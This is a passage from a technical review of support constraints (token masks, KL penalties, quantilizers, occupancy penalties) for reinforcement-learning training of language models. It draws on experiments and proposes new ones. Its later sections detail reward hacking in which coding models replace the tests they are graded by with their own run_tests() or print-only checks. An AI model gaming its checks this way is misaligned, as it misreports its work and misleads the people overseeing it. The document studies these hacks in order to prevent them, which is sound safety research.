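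For instance, suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. The reference model earns a reward above a million once in $10^{18}$ texts. A policy that does so once in 100,000 texts, and otherwise copies the reference model, gains at least 10 in expected reward at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model gains essentially no true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They extend the proof to language models that write one token at a time. They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed,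 and the true value has no upper limit.

A quantilizer's performance also depends on the tails of the error and the true value. Kwa and colleagues consider sampling from the reference model and keeping only texts that score above a cut-off, which amounts to a quantilizer whose $q$ shrinks as the cut-off rises. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the kept texts falls back to the reference model's average as the cut-off rises, because the highest scores go to the texts with the largest errors.

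Independence between the error and the true value matters as much as the tails. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value follows a normal distribution. The error has twice the spread of the true value when the true value is near average, and is zero otherwise. Both are light-tailed, but the highest scores come from average texts with large positive errors. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured also looked light-tailed, yet earlier experiments found overoptimisation, where heavy training on a learned reward lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this kind explains those results.

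Those measurements covered two openly available reward models. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, the rewards were approximately normally distributed. On random tokens, the result for Starling was ambiguous, while the rewards from a smaller model again looked normal. The measurements also included an adversarial search for high-reward token sequences. A policy that wrote the best sequence from that search 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama 7B-chat and would gain only 0.026 in reward. This is decent evidence that the theorem's worst case did not apply to these models. But sampling is a poor way to find extreme values, and the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

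A mask would also have worked on the adversarial text. Its log-probability was about −1,340 over 133 tokens, a geometric mean probability of about 0.00004 per token, so any absolute threshold above that would have blocked it. If the worst errors occur in fluent text, the mask will not remove them.

The theorem doesn't apply to a pass-or-fail reward for code, because a reward between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail. The danger there is that a hack earns the full reward and $\beta$ is too small for the KL penalty to outweigh it, as in the first example.

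### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

Agents act many times in a row, and each action affects the situation they face next. In the traffic simulator of Laidlaw and colleagues, some cars are autonomous and trained to raise average speed. They learned to block the on-ramps by stopping on them for good, which human drivers hardly ever do. The highway traffic sped up, while the drivers behind the stopped cars waited indefinitely.

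Individual actions can look much more normal than this. In the glucose task, a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy whose doses are close to the base policy's and slightly lower on average, but the patient's glucose levels still end up far outside the healthy range.

Suppose a base policy picks a low or a normal dose with equal probability, and a trained policy picks the low one 60% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats per dose. But after 1,000 doses, the trained policy has given about 600 low ones, a total the base policy would almost never reach, since it would give about 500 with a standard deviation of 16. A mask helps even less here. Both doses have a probability of 0.5 under the base policy, so the mask allows both, and the trained policy may give the low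 dose every time.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time, with later steps counting less, that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. They measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})=\mathbb E_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

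Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let $\Delta\tilde R$ and $\Delta R$ be the gains in proxy and true reward over the base policy, each in standard deviations. Their theorem is

$$\Delta R\ge\frac1r\left(\Delta\tilde R-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})}\right)$$

The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain has variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. The square root term is the most this part can add to the proxy at a given divergence from the base policy. If the proxy rises by more than that, the true reward must have risen too. With $r=0.8$ and a divergence of 4, the proxy has to rise by more than 1.2 standard deviations to guarantee this. The theorem also requires that the policy never do anything the base policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities alone cannot,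 in general, give such a guarantee.

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence as behaviour becomes rarer under the base policy. If a policy spends all its time in a situation where the base policy spends a millionth of its time, the KL divergence is 13.8 and the chi-squared divergence is about a million. If we treat a whole response as one action, the chi-squared divergence under a mask with a threshold of 0.05 can reach $10^{26}$ after 20 tokens. The theorem still holds at that value, but it guarantees nothing unless the proxy rises by trillions of standard deviations.

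The occupancy divergence can't be computed directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and use its output as the penalty. They tried KL and chi-squared versions of both kinds of penalty in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs for the best version of each kind. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

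| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action penalty | not run |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

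Both kinds of penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one, but the action penalties brought no real improvement over the base policy on the pandemic and glucose tasks. Chi-squared usually did as well as KL or better, but the best pandemic result used KL. The chatbot's "true" reward was a larger reward model. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for the chatbot because it gives a single response, but they can differ for agents that use tools over many turns.

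These results somewhat overstate what a designer can expect, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which designers do not have. The strength the theorem recommends also depends on $r$, and estimating $r$ takes some measurements of the true reward. Staying close to the base policy also limited the improvement. In the pandemic task, the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the improvement from training on the true reward.

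### What each constraint bounds

| Constraint | What it bounds | Level | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token mask with threshold $\epsilon$ | The rarity of each token; a text of $T$ tokens becomes less than $\epsilon^{-T}$ times as likely | Single token | Which allowed text the policy writes, and how often |
| KL penalty of strength $\beta$ | Nothing outright; each nat of average divergence costs $\beta$ in reward | Whole response, or each action of an agent | Making a rare text common if the extra reward exceeds the cost; drift in the states an agent reaches |
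| Quantilizer with fraction $q$ | The probability of every action, and any non-negative expected cost, at $1/q$ times the reference | Whatever counts as one action, ideally a whole response or run | Harm up to that limit; a build-up of harm over separate choices |
| Chi-squared occupancy penalty | The loss of true reward, given the correlation $r$ and the size of the divergence | States and actions over a whole run | Harm the base policy already does; large departures that raise the proxy by more than the penalty |

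## Experiments that trained under a support constraint

The bounds above describe the worst that a constraint permits. The reward, the reference model and the training method also affect what a policy learns in practice. Most researchers who have trained under support constraints wanted better or more stable learning, not safety. Support constraints come from offline reinforcement learning, where an estimate of an action's value can be badly wrong if the action is missing from the training data.

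### Batch-constrained Q-learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything for itself. Many methods learn a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

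The maximum runs over every action, including those that never occur in the recordings, whose values the network can only extrapolate. If it greatly overestimates one of them, that estimate becomes the maximum and inflates the target for the previous state, then the one before that. An agent that could act would try the action, get a low reward and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't do this.

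The overestimation grows with the number of actions. Suppose all actions are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. With three actions, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With 50,000 actions, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, it is too high by more than 4 on average.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) tested offline methods on Atari games. The data was ten million steps of play from a partly trained agent, which acted at random a fifth of the time in most episodes. Standard methods did poorly on this data, and the existing offline methods did not beat the agent that produced it.

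They then adapted batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto had helped to develop for continuous actions. The discrete version trains a model $G$ to imitate the recordings and allows an action only if

$$\frac{G(a\mid s)}{\max_b G(b\mid s)}>\tau$$

This is the min-p rule, with $G$ as the reference model and $\tau$ in place of $\beta$. The only difference is that BCQ's inequality is strict, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the rule with $\ge$, as in min-p. BCQ applies the rule when the agent chooses an action and inside the maximum in the training target, so an untried action cannot inflate the estimates. At $\tau=0$ the method becomes ordinary Q-learning, and at $\tau=1$ it imitates the recordings.

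BCQ beat the other offline methods and matched or exceeded the recorded agent with its random actions removed. Fujimoto and colleagues compare this to robust imitation learning and concede that only matching the recorded agent is often not good enough. According to the survey, if the recorded agent never takes the best action in some state, BCQ cannot discover that action, however much data it has. A frozen mask on a language model has the same limitation if a useful token is always below the threshold.

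*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) had already tried a discrete version of BCQ on chatbots. There were few recorded conversations, so it replaced the imitation model with a pretrained language model, which supplied the candidate words. This is roughly the arrangement that the safety proposal needs. However, Fujimoto and colleagues report that a method based on a KL penalty did better than this version of BCQ on dialogue. Their thresholded version beat the same KL method on Atari, so neither kind of constraint was better in general.

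### Constraining the support or the density

Suppose the recorded agent takes three actions with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the second is the best. With $\tau=0.05$, BCQ allows the first two, and the new agent may take the second every time. A density constraint instead limits how far the new agent's action probabilities can move from the recorded ones. Always taking the second action has a KL divergence of 2.4 nats from the recorded behaviour, so a tight KL limit forbids it, even though the recordings contain plenty of examples of that action. The same limit allows some use of the third action, which BCQ rules out.

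The main argument for support constraints in offline learning is that recordings of mediocre behaviour can contain good actions, but a learner that has to copy how often each action was taken will stay mediocre.

BEAR, another offline method from 2019, is also meant to constrain the support, but does so less directly. It samples a few actions from the policy and a few from an imitation model, and limits a statistical distance between the two sets. With so few samples, the distance is more sensitive to actions far from the data than to differences in how often each action is chosen.

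SPIBB, which Fujimoto and colleagues also describe, instead keeps the recorded agent's probability for any action with too little data and gives the remaining probability to the best of the well-documented actions. Applied to a language model, this rule would leave a token with a probability of 0.001 at 0.001, whatever its reward. Training could not make rare tokens common, but the policy could still use them occasionally where they made sense. As with a mask, common tokens could still become much more frequent.

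### BSPO and learned rewards

A reward model is a network that learns from examples of human preferences to score responses. Like a Q-function, it can give badly wrong scores to inputs unlike its training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), which uses a support constraint to keep the policy to responses that the reward model scores reliably.

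Their reference model predicts the next token in the reward model's training data. To build it, they keep the reward model's original output layer for predicting text, add a second one for the score, and train both together. The reference model estimates whether the reward model was trained on similar text, not whether people often write such text. It is different from both the policy's base model and the model the policy started from.

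BSPO changes the value estimates that guide training. Let $b(a\mid s)$ be the reference probability. Then

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')]&\text{if }b(a\mid s)>0\\[2pt]Q_{\min}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest possible value. In practice the threshold is $10^{-4}$ instead of zero. There is no mask on the sampler. The policy can still write an unsupported token, but training then treats this as the worst possible move and makes it less likely.

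Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, this procedure improves the policy at every step until it reaches the supported policy that is best according to the reward model. If the reward model wrongly gives a supported response the highest score, the procedure still converges to that response.

It therefore matters how often the reward model overrates supported responses, and the paper has some evidence on this. The experiments use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. Dai and colleagues trained it from Llama3-8B on 57,000 preference pairs, used it to relabel 30,000 examples, and trained smaller proxy models on those. They then collected responses a policy produced during ordinary training, paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same one higher.

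In one run, they agreed on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. With two other random seeds, the figures were 71.56% against 62.25%, and 74.81% against 59.01%. The share of unsupported responses also grew during training.

The gap is large and consistent, but rare tokens may not account for all of it. A single unsupported token makes a whole response unsupported, so the chance of this rises with length. If each token had a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, 39% of 100-token responses would contain one, compared with 92% of 500-token responses. Under ordinary training, responses grew almost to the maximum length, and length is a well-known way to exploit reward models, so some of the proxy's errors on unsupported responses may be due to their length. The proxy was also wrong about a quarter of the time on supported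 responses, which leaves many errors that a policy could exploit even under the constraint.

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B against proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They compared BSPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with four modified versions of PPO. One added a KL penalty, another capped the proxy reward, and two combined the scores of four reward models cautiously. The proxy reward rose under every method. The gold reward rose and then fell under most of the other methods, but under BSPO it kept rising at all three proxy sizes and ended highest. The number of unsupported tokens per response climbed steeply as the other methods began to overoptimise, but stayed low under BSPO.

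Dai and colleagues also trained with KL penalties of several strengths and plotted gold reward against distance from the starting model. BSPO's gold reward was still rising well beyond the distances at which the KL runs' gold reward had started to fall. A policy can evidently move far from its starting model without exploiting the reward model's errors, if it keeps to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

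Thresholds from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ worked about equally well, but $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-3}$ slowed improvement. Dai and colleagues suggest that the lowest threshold let some unfamiliar tokens through and that the highest wrongly penalised ordinary ones. A safety mask with a threshold of 0.01 would be ten times stricter than the $10^{-3}$ setting, although results for a penalty with this particular reference model may not carry over to a mask.

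BSPO also performed well when 15% of the proxy's training labels were wrong, and on a smaller dataset where the proxy was less accurate. All these results depend on scores from the gold model, which is also a learned network. Its scores are more consistent than people's but may be unreliable on strange text. A bad response that both models score highly would count as a real improvement.

In a further experiment without the gold model, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model directly on the original preference data and had GPT-4o compare the results. PPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 50.8% at step 79 to 46.8% at step 158, while BSPO's rose from 57.5% to 61.5%. The win rate of the more cautious of the two reward-model ensembles fell from 53.2% to 51.8%. These results make it less likely that BSPO's advantage is an artefact of the gold model, but the experiment did not include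 a KL penalty for comparison.

### TrufLL and its frozen mask

Martin and colleagues developed TrufLL, which blocks rare tokens, whereas BSPO only discourages them. They wanted to test whether a policy could learn to write without labelled examples, using a language model only to narrow its choice of words.

The policy was a small network that started with random weights and learned to write questions about pictures. A separate model answered each question, and the reward depended on whether its answer was the intended one. The experiments used CLEVR, which has computer-generated pictures of simple objects and a vocabulary of 86 words, and VQAv2, which has photographs and a vocabulary of 14,810 words.

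Martin and colleagues tried two frozen reference models on each dataset. One was trained on the dataset's own questions. The other was GPT-2 for VQAv2, and for CLEVR it was a small model trained on two related datasets. An absolute threshold gave the best results, at 0.05 on CLEVR and between 0.005 and 0.0075 on VQAv2. The scores below are the share of questions that led to the intended answer.

| Method | CLEVR | VQAv2 |
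|---|---|---|
| From scratch, no constraint | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| From scratch, KL penalty, dataset model | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| From scratch, KL penalty, outside model | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| From scratch, mask, dataset model | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| From scratch, mask, outside model | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Trained on labelled questions | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Trained on labelled questions, then on the reward | 0.44 | 0.41 |

With GPT-2 as the reference, a KL penalty left the VQAv2 score at 0.01, while a mask raised it to 0.34. A policy that starts with random weights and chooses among thousands of words almost never produces a question that earns a reward. The mask limits the choice to a few plausible words at each step, so the policy produces some good questions by chance and can learn from them. On CLEVR, the outside model's mask left an average of 3.3 words to choose from at each step.

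These policies needed the mask mainly because they were trained from scratch, whereas a modern language model can already write. In one variant, which is closer to fine-tuning, the policy first learned from labelled questions and then trained on the reward under the dataset model's mask. Adding this hard mask to the procedure improved the score on CLEVR from 0.44 to 0.61 but worsened it on VQAv2 from 0.41 to 0.33. On VQAv2, the ten questions the masked policy wrote for each picture were virtually identical.

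Some questions written under the mask earned the reward but were still poor. For a photograph of a black cat, the policy under GPT-2's mask wrote "What color can these cats look like in real life?", and the question-answering model gave the intended answer, black. Human raters scored this policy's English about as highly as that of the systems trained on labelled questions, but thought its questions suited the picture and answer less well. The mask could keep the questions fluent, but it couldn't make them relevant because GPT-2 never received the picture.

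Martin and colleagues also compared several kinds of mask on CLEVR. With the outside model, top-k at 10 scored 0.52, slightly above the 0.48 from the absolute threshold. But its questions had a perplexity (a measure of how improbable text is under a language model) of about 151, compared with 3.0 for the threshold. Top-k at 10 always allows ten words, even when only two or three make sense, and the policy used some of the others to earn reward.

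### Removing the mask

In the experiments above, the mask stayed on during testing. Martin and colleagues also trained versions meant to work without it. The table compares the two and gives the average share of probability that the unmasked policy assigned to words the mask would have allowed.

| Dataset and reference model | Mask kept | Mask removed | Probability on allowed words |
|---|---|---|---|
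| CLEVR, dataset model | 0.56 | 0.50 | 96% |
| CLEVR, outside model | 0.48 | 0.41 | 95% |
| VQAv2, dataset model | 0.35 | 0.07 | 8% |
| VQAv2, GPT-2 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 7% |

On CLEVR, the policy had mostly learned to keep to the allowed words without the mask. On VQAv2, it put more than 90% of its probability on words that the mask had always blocked, and wrote incoherent text. A model trained under a mask may therefore fail if it is released without one.

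However, the two versions also had different training losses. The version that keeps the mask trains the masked policy directly. The other version samples from the masked policy but updates the unmasked one, so its loss includes a correction factor, $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{mask}}(a\mid s)$. For an allowed word, this ratio is the share of the unmasked policy's probability that lies on allowed words, and it scales down what the policy learns from a good question.

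At the start of training, that share is tiny on VQAv2, because a policy with random weights spreads its probability roughly evenly and a threshold of 0.005 allows at most 199 words, or 1.3% of the vocabulary. On CLEVR, the dataset model's mask allowed an average of 4.4 words out of 86, or about 5%. The weaker signal may explain part of the failure on VQAv2. Isolating the effect of removing the mask would require training a single policy and testing it with and without the mask.

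A KL penalty towards the reference model helped in one case, the dataset model on VQAv2. It raised the share of probability on allowed words from 8% to 71% and the score from 0.07 to 0.12, still far below the 0.35 reached when the mask was kept. With GPT-2, the share rose to 47%, but numerical problems in training reduced the score to zero. On CLEVR, the penalty lowered the scores.

### Masks that follow the policy

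NLPO, the method in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, takes a top-p mask from a periodically refreshed copy of the policy. The mask was meant to make training more stable by reducing the number of possible actions. NLPO also kept a KL penalty towards the starting model.

In the paper's film-review task, GPT-2 had to continue a review as positively as possible, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The table gives the average classifier score and perplexity over five runs.

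| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO with KL penalty | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

Without the KL penalty, the models learned to write stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review had said so far. The mask didn't prevent this reward hack because the copy that supplied the mask was learning the same phrases, so the mask soon allowed them. A frozen mask might not have done much better, because this phrase is ordinary in a film review.

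In a separate set of runs that kept the KL penalty, tightening the mask lowered the sentiment score from 0.637 at $p=0.9$ to 0.588 at $p=0.5$ and 0.579 at $p=0.1$, while perplexity hardly changed. The score also varied with the refresh interval. It was 0.594 with a refresh every iteration, 0.637 with one every 20 iterations and 0.603 with one every 50. The standard deviations were around 0.02, so the small differences could easily be noise, but the drop at low $p$ looks real.

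The starting model did poorly on two other tasks, writing a sentence using a given set of words and describing part of a table. When it was used as the reference for a KL penalty, the policy learned to repeat pieces of its input. Using a reference model that had first been trained on worked examples reduced the problem. The paper warns that masks carry the same risk, because a mask from a model that lacks the language of a task will remove the wrong words. This is a reason not to assume that a raw base model is the best reference for the safety proposal, even though it has had no chance to learn hacks from a reward.

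Li and colleagues use a min-p mask against numerical errors, with a threshold of about 2.3 in a million, and this mask is also based on the current policy. They call the method dynamic vocabulary pruning and tested it by training Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems, with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Training stayed stable with the mask but soon collapsed without a correction. When the mask was combined with a second correction method, the model's score on AIME25, a set of competition problems, was 26.55% higher than the best score that uncorrected training reached before it collapsed.

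So a fairly recent model can learn long mathematical arguments under a hard mask, at least when the mask is this loose and moves with the policy. Li and colleagues also bound the reward that such a mask can cost. If $J$ is a policy's expected reward without the mask and $J_{\text{mask}}$ its expected reward with it, then

$$|J_{\text{mask}}-J|\le R_{\max}\,T\,(1-Z_{\min})$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $T$ is the length of the response and $Z_{\min}$ is the smallest share of probability that the mask keeps in any context. With rewards between 0 and 1 and 16,384 tokens, the bound is informative only if the mask never removes more than 0.006% of the probability. Li and colleagues expect theirs to remove practically nothing in nearly all contexts. A mask strict enough to block hacks would probably remove far more. If it removed 1% in some context, the bound would be useless for any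 response longer than 100 tokens.

### The experiment that would test the proposal

The methods differ in where the reference model comes from and what the constraint is for.

| Method | Reference model | Frozen or moving | Hard or soft | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete BCQ | Imitation of recorded play | Fixed recordings | Hard | Avoid wrong values for untried actions | Matched or beat the recorded agent |
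| BSPO | Next-token model of the reward model's training data | Frozen | Soft | Keep the reward model on familiar text | Gold reward kept rising |
| TrufLL | GPT-2 or a small language model | Frozen | Hard | Learn to write from scratch | Large gains with the mask on; collapse on VQAv2 without it |
| NLPO | Copy of the policy | Moving | Hard, plus a KL penalty | Stable training | Small gains; still hacked without the KL penalty |
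| Dynamic vocabulary pruning | Current policy | Moving | Hard | Avoid numerical errors | Stable training on maths |

None of these experiments used a hard mask from a current language model's own frozen base model while training it on a task with a known reward hack. BSPO comes closest to testing reward hacking and TrufLL comes closest to using such a mask, but their results cannot simply be combined.

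The type of reward is one obstacle to generalising these results. BCQ and BSPO work because a learned function makes mistakes where it has little data, and the constraint keeps the policy away from those places. A test suite for code isn't learned from data, so it has no such mistakes for the constraint to avoid. A program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs will pass even if every line is ordinary code. The argument from offline learning therefore gives no reason to expect a mask to reduce hacks of this kind.

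A direct test could use ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by hacking, and ordinary coding tasks to measure lost skill. Researchers would train copies of one model with no mask, with a mask based on the frozen base model, and with a mask based on the current policy at the same threshold. Comparing the two masks would show whether freezing the reference matters or whether cutting off rare tokens alone has the same effect. Researchers would also need to test each masked copy with the mask removed and repeat the comparison at several thresholds.

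Another check would take much less compute because it needs no training. Researchers could take transcripts of models that have already hacked their tests, compute each token's probability under the base model, and record the lowest one in each transcript. That probability is the highest absolute threshold at which the mask would have allowed the hack as written. The same calculation on honest solutions would show how many of them each threshold would block.

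## Reward hacks and harmful acts built from likely actions

Reinforcement learning gives a reason to doubt the first premise, that harmful behaviour needs actions that are improbable under the reference model. Training can reward a hack only after the policy has produced it, and early in training the policy mostly produces actions that were likely under the model it started from.

### Training reinforces only what it samples

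Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, often 16, and the algorithm compares their rewards. Response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. A response the policy did not generate has no direct effect on the update.

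If only one response in a group of 16 earns the reward, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, whereas if eight earn it, each has an advantage of 1. So training reinforces a hack most strongly on problems the policy can't solve legitimately.

Suppose a hack requires three choices, each with a probability of 0.05 given the text before it, and all its other tokens are nearly certain. Every token passes an absolute threshold of 0.01, but the policy writes the whole hack with probability $0.05^3$, or 1.25 in 10,000. In 50,000 attempts, we should expect about six hacks, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.2%.

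That is a small training run by current standards. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes over 100 million attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning. At that scale, a hack that takes six such choices would occur once or twice if it were possible in every task.

A mask can still stop a hack that depends on one very unlikely step, though not one made of several moderately unlikely steps. For example, another hack might have the same total probability, 1.25 in 10,000, because of a single very unlikely token. A model trained without a mask would find it just as often, but a threshold of 0.01 would block it.

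Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, state the sampling argument formally. Let $s(x,y)$ measure how strongly a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ shows some trait, and let $T$ be the average of $s$ over the policy's responses. If a training step multiplies the probability of each prompt and response by $\omega(x,y)$, then

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

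This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. If no response shows the trait, $s$ is zero everywhere, so the covariance is zero and the trait cannot grow. A language model gives every text some probability, so in practice the trait's growth is limited by how often the policy samples responses that show it.

Hacking can become more common even when no successful hack is rewarded, because a neural network uses the same weights for many responses, and rewarding one response can make similar ones more likely. The researchers who built the coding environment described below removed every successful hack from the updates, but the hack rate still rose gradually to 0.9%. The updates continued to reward responses that solved the problem and also tried to overwrite the tests, which is probably why the model kept hacking.

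### Drift under frozen and moving references

The sampling argument applies to the current policy, which may be very different from the reference model after a thousand updates. Suppose that at some point in a coding task, the reference model gives a probability of 0.05 to skipping a slow test, 0.001 to deleting a failing one, and 0.00001 to replacing the whole test program. Suppose also that all three earn reward, and that once the policy does one of them often, its probability of doing the next rises to 0.05 because the two are similar. Without a mask, the policy can learn all three in turn.

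A mask taken from a regularly refreshed copy of the policy only delays this. With a threshold of 0.01, it blocks deletion at first. Once skipping is common, deletion has a probability of 0.05 in the refreshed copy, so the mask allows it. The mask later allows replacing the test program in the same way. A frozen mask still assigns deletion a probability of 0.001 in that context, so it blocks deletion however long training lasts. A frozen mask mainly adds this protection against gradual drift to the limits that sampling already imposes.

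However, a frozen mask does not stop drift within a single response. The policy can still raise a blocked token's probability through what it writes beforehand, for example by describing the tests as obsolete in a few comments.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured drift in a model's weights. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems with a loophole in the prompt. The proxy reward reached about 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. The main direction of the weight change also shifted more between steps 20 and 80 than it did in a run without hacking.

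They then confined the updates to directions learned from a short period of supervised training on clean data. After two passes, the true reward was between 0.51 and 0.53. This is some evidence that a fixed anchor can limit drift, but the study was preliminary and used one small model, and the anchor was a set of directions in the weights, not a list of allowed tokens. Deng and colleagues also mention positive early results from updating the trusted directions during training, so freezing them may not be necessary.

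### Coding models that replace their own tests

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming exercises from the website LeetCode. Each exercise includes a statement that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the response defines its own `run_tests()`, the grader uses that version and gives full marks as long as it runs without an error. The prompt does not mention this loophole. A response counts as a hack if its solution is wrong but its own test function passes.

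Zhao and colleagues found no hacks before training. If they sampled one response to each of their 150 test problems, the true rate could still have been as high as about 2%. The environment's creators had measured the same model more precisely and found that it hacked, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. They sampled 256 responses per update, so that rate would produce about one attempt every four updates. Hacking became dominant after 80 to 100 updates, and the trained models hacked about 79% of the time.

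The 0.09% rate isn't enough to tell whether a mask would have blocked the hack, because the hack takes two choices. The model has to start a second function after finishing its solution, then give that function the right name. If one choice has a probability of 0.0009 and the other is nearly certain, a threshold of 0.01 blocks the hack. If each has a probability of 0.03, the hack is just as likely overall, but the mask allows both choices. The name `run_tests` appears in the prompt, which should make it fairly likely once the model has started a new function.

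Other models did not need a rare step to start reward hacking. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B write access to the test function without telling them to use it. From the first update, the models tried to rewrite the tests in a large share of their responses. Wu and Tang chose models released before reinforcement learning on checkable rewards became standard, so this behavior probably did not come from earlier training on tasks with hackable rewards.

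The models' first attempts to rewrite the tests mostly failed because they wrote real checks that their own solutions could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, they went back to trying to solve the problems but seldom succeeded. They then rewrote the tests again, replacing the checks with `print` statements, which always pass. By the end, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%, despite a weak KL penalty of 0.001. Their honest success rates on LeetCode were 1.2% and 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% after training without write access. To prevent this hack, a mask would have had to block either rewriting tests, which was already common, or `print`, which is among the most common words in Python.

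The models seem to have returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept writing honest solutions, but Llama-3.2-3B still went back to hacking. When Wu and Tang capped the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. A mask that makes correct solutions harder to write could have the same effect, because the model would then earn less reward from correct solutions relative to the hacks the mask allows.

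Zhao and colleagues compared several ways to prevent the hack. The table gives their results under the system prompt used for training, which describes the model as an expert programmer. The exception is inoculation, which trains under a prompt that describes the loophole and permits its use.

| Training | Correct solutions (%) | Hacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO alone | 45.4 ± 6.3 | 49.8 ± 7.8 |
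| With KL penalty | 40.7 ± 1.8 | 0.0 |
| With inoculation | 39.1 ± 3.7 | 42.7 ± 10.4 |
| With KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2 ± 3.8 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |

After GRPO alone, the model hacked 53.6% of the time even when the prompt told it not to. The ordinary KL penalty, set to 0.05, fifty times the strength Wu and Tang used, eliminated the hack, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's under every prompt tested. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty worked largely by preventing useful change.

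This protection might not last, judging by the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Passing the tests is worth 3 points, so at a penalty strength of 0.05 the formula multiplies a hack's weight relative to a failed solution by $e^{60}$. GRPO rescales the rewards, which changes the exponent, but the factor is still enormous. A correct solution gets the same boost as a hack, so where the untrained model often succeeds, honest solutions would stay far more common than hacks. On problems it almost never solves, the best policy would hack nearly every time. The penalty may only have slowed learning enough that the hack did not take hold in 200 updates.

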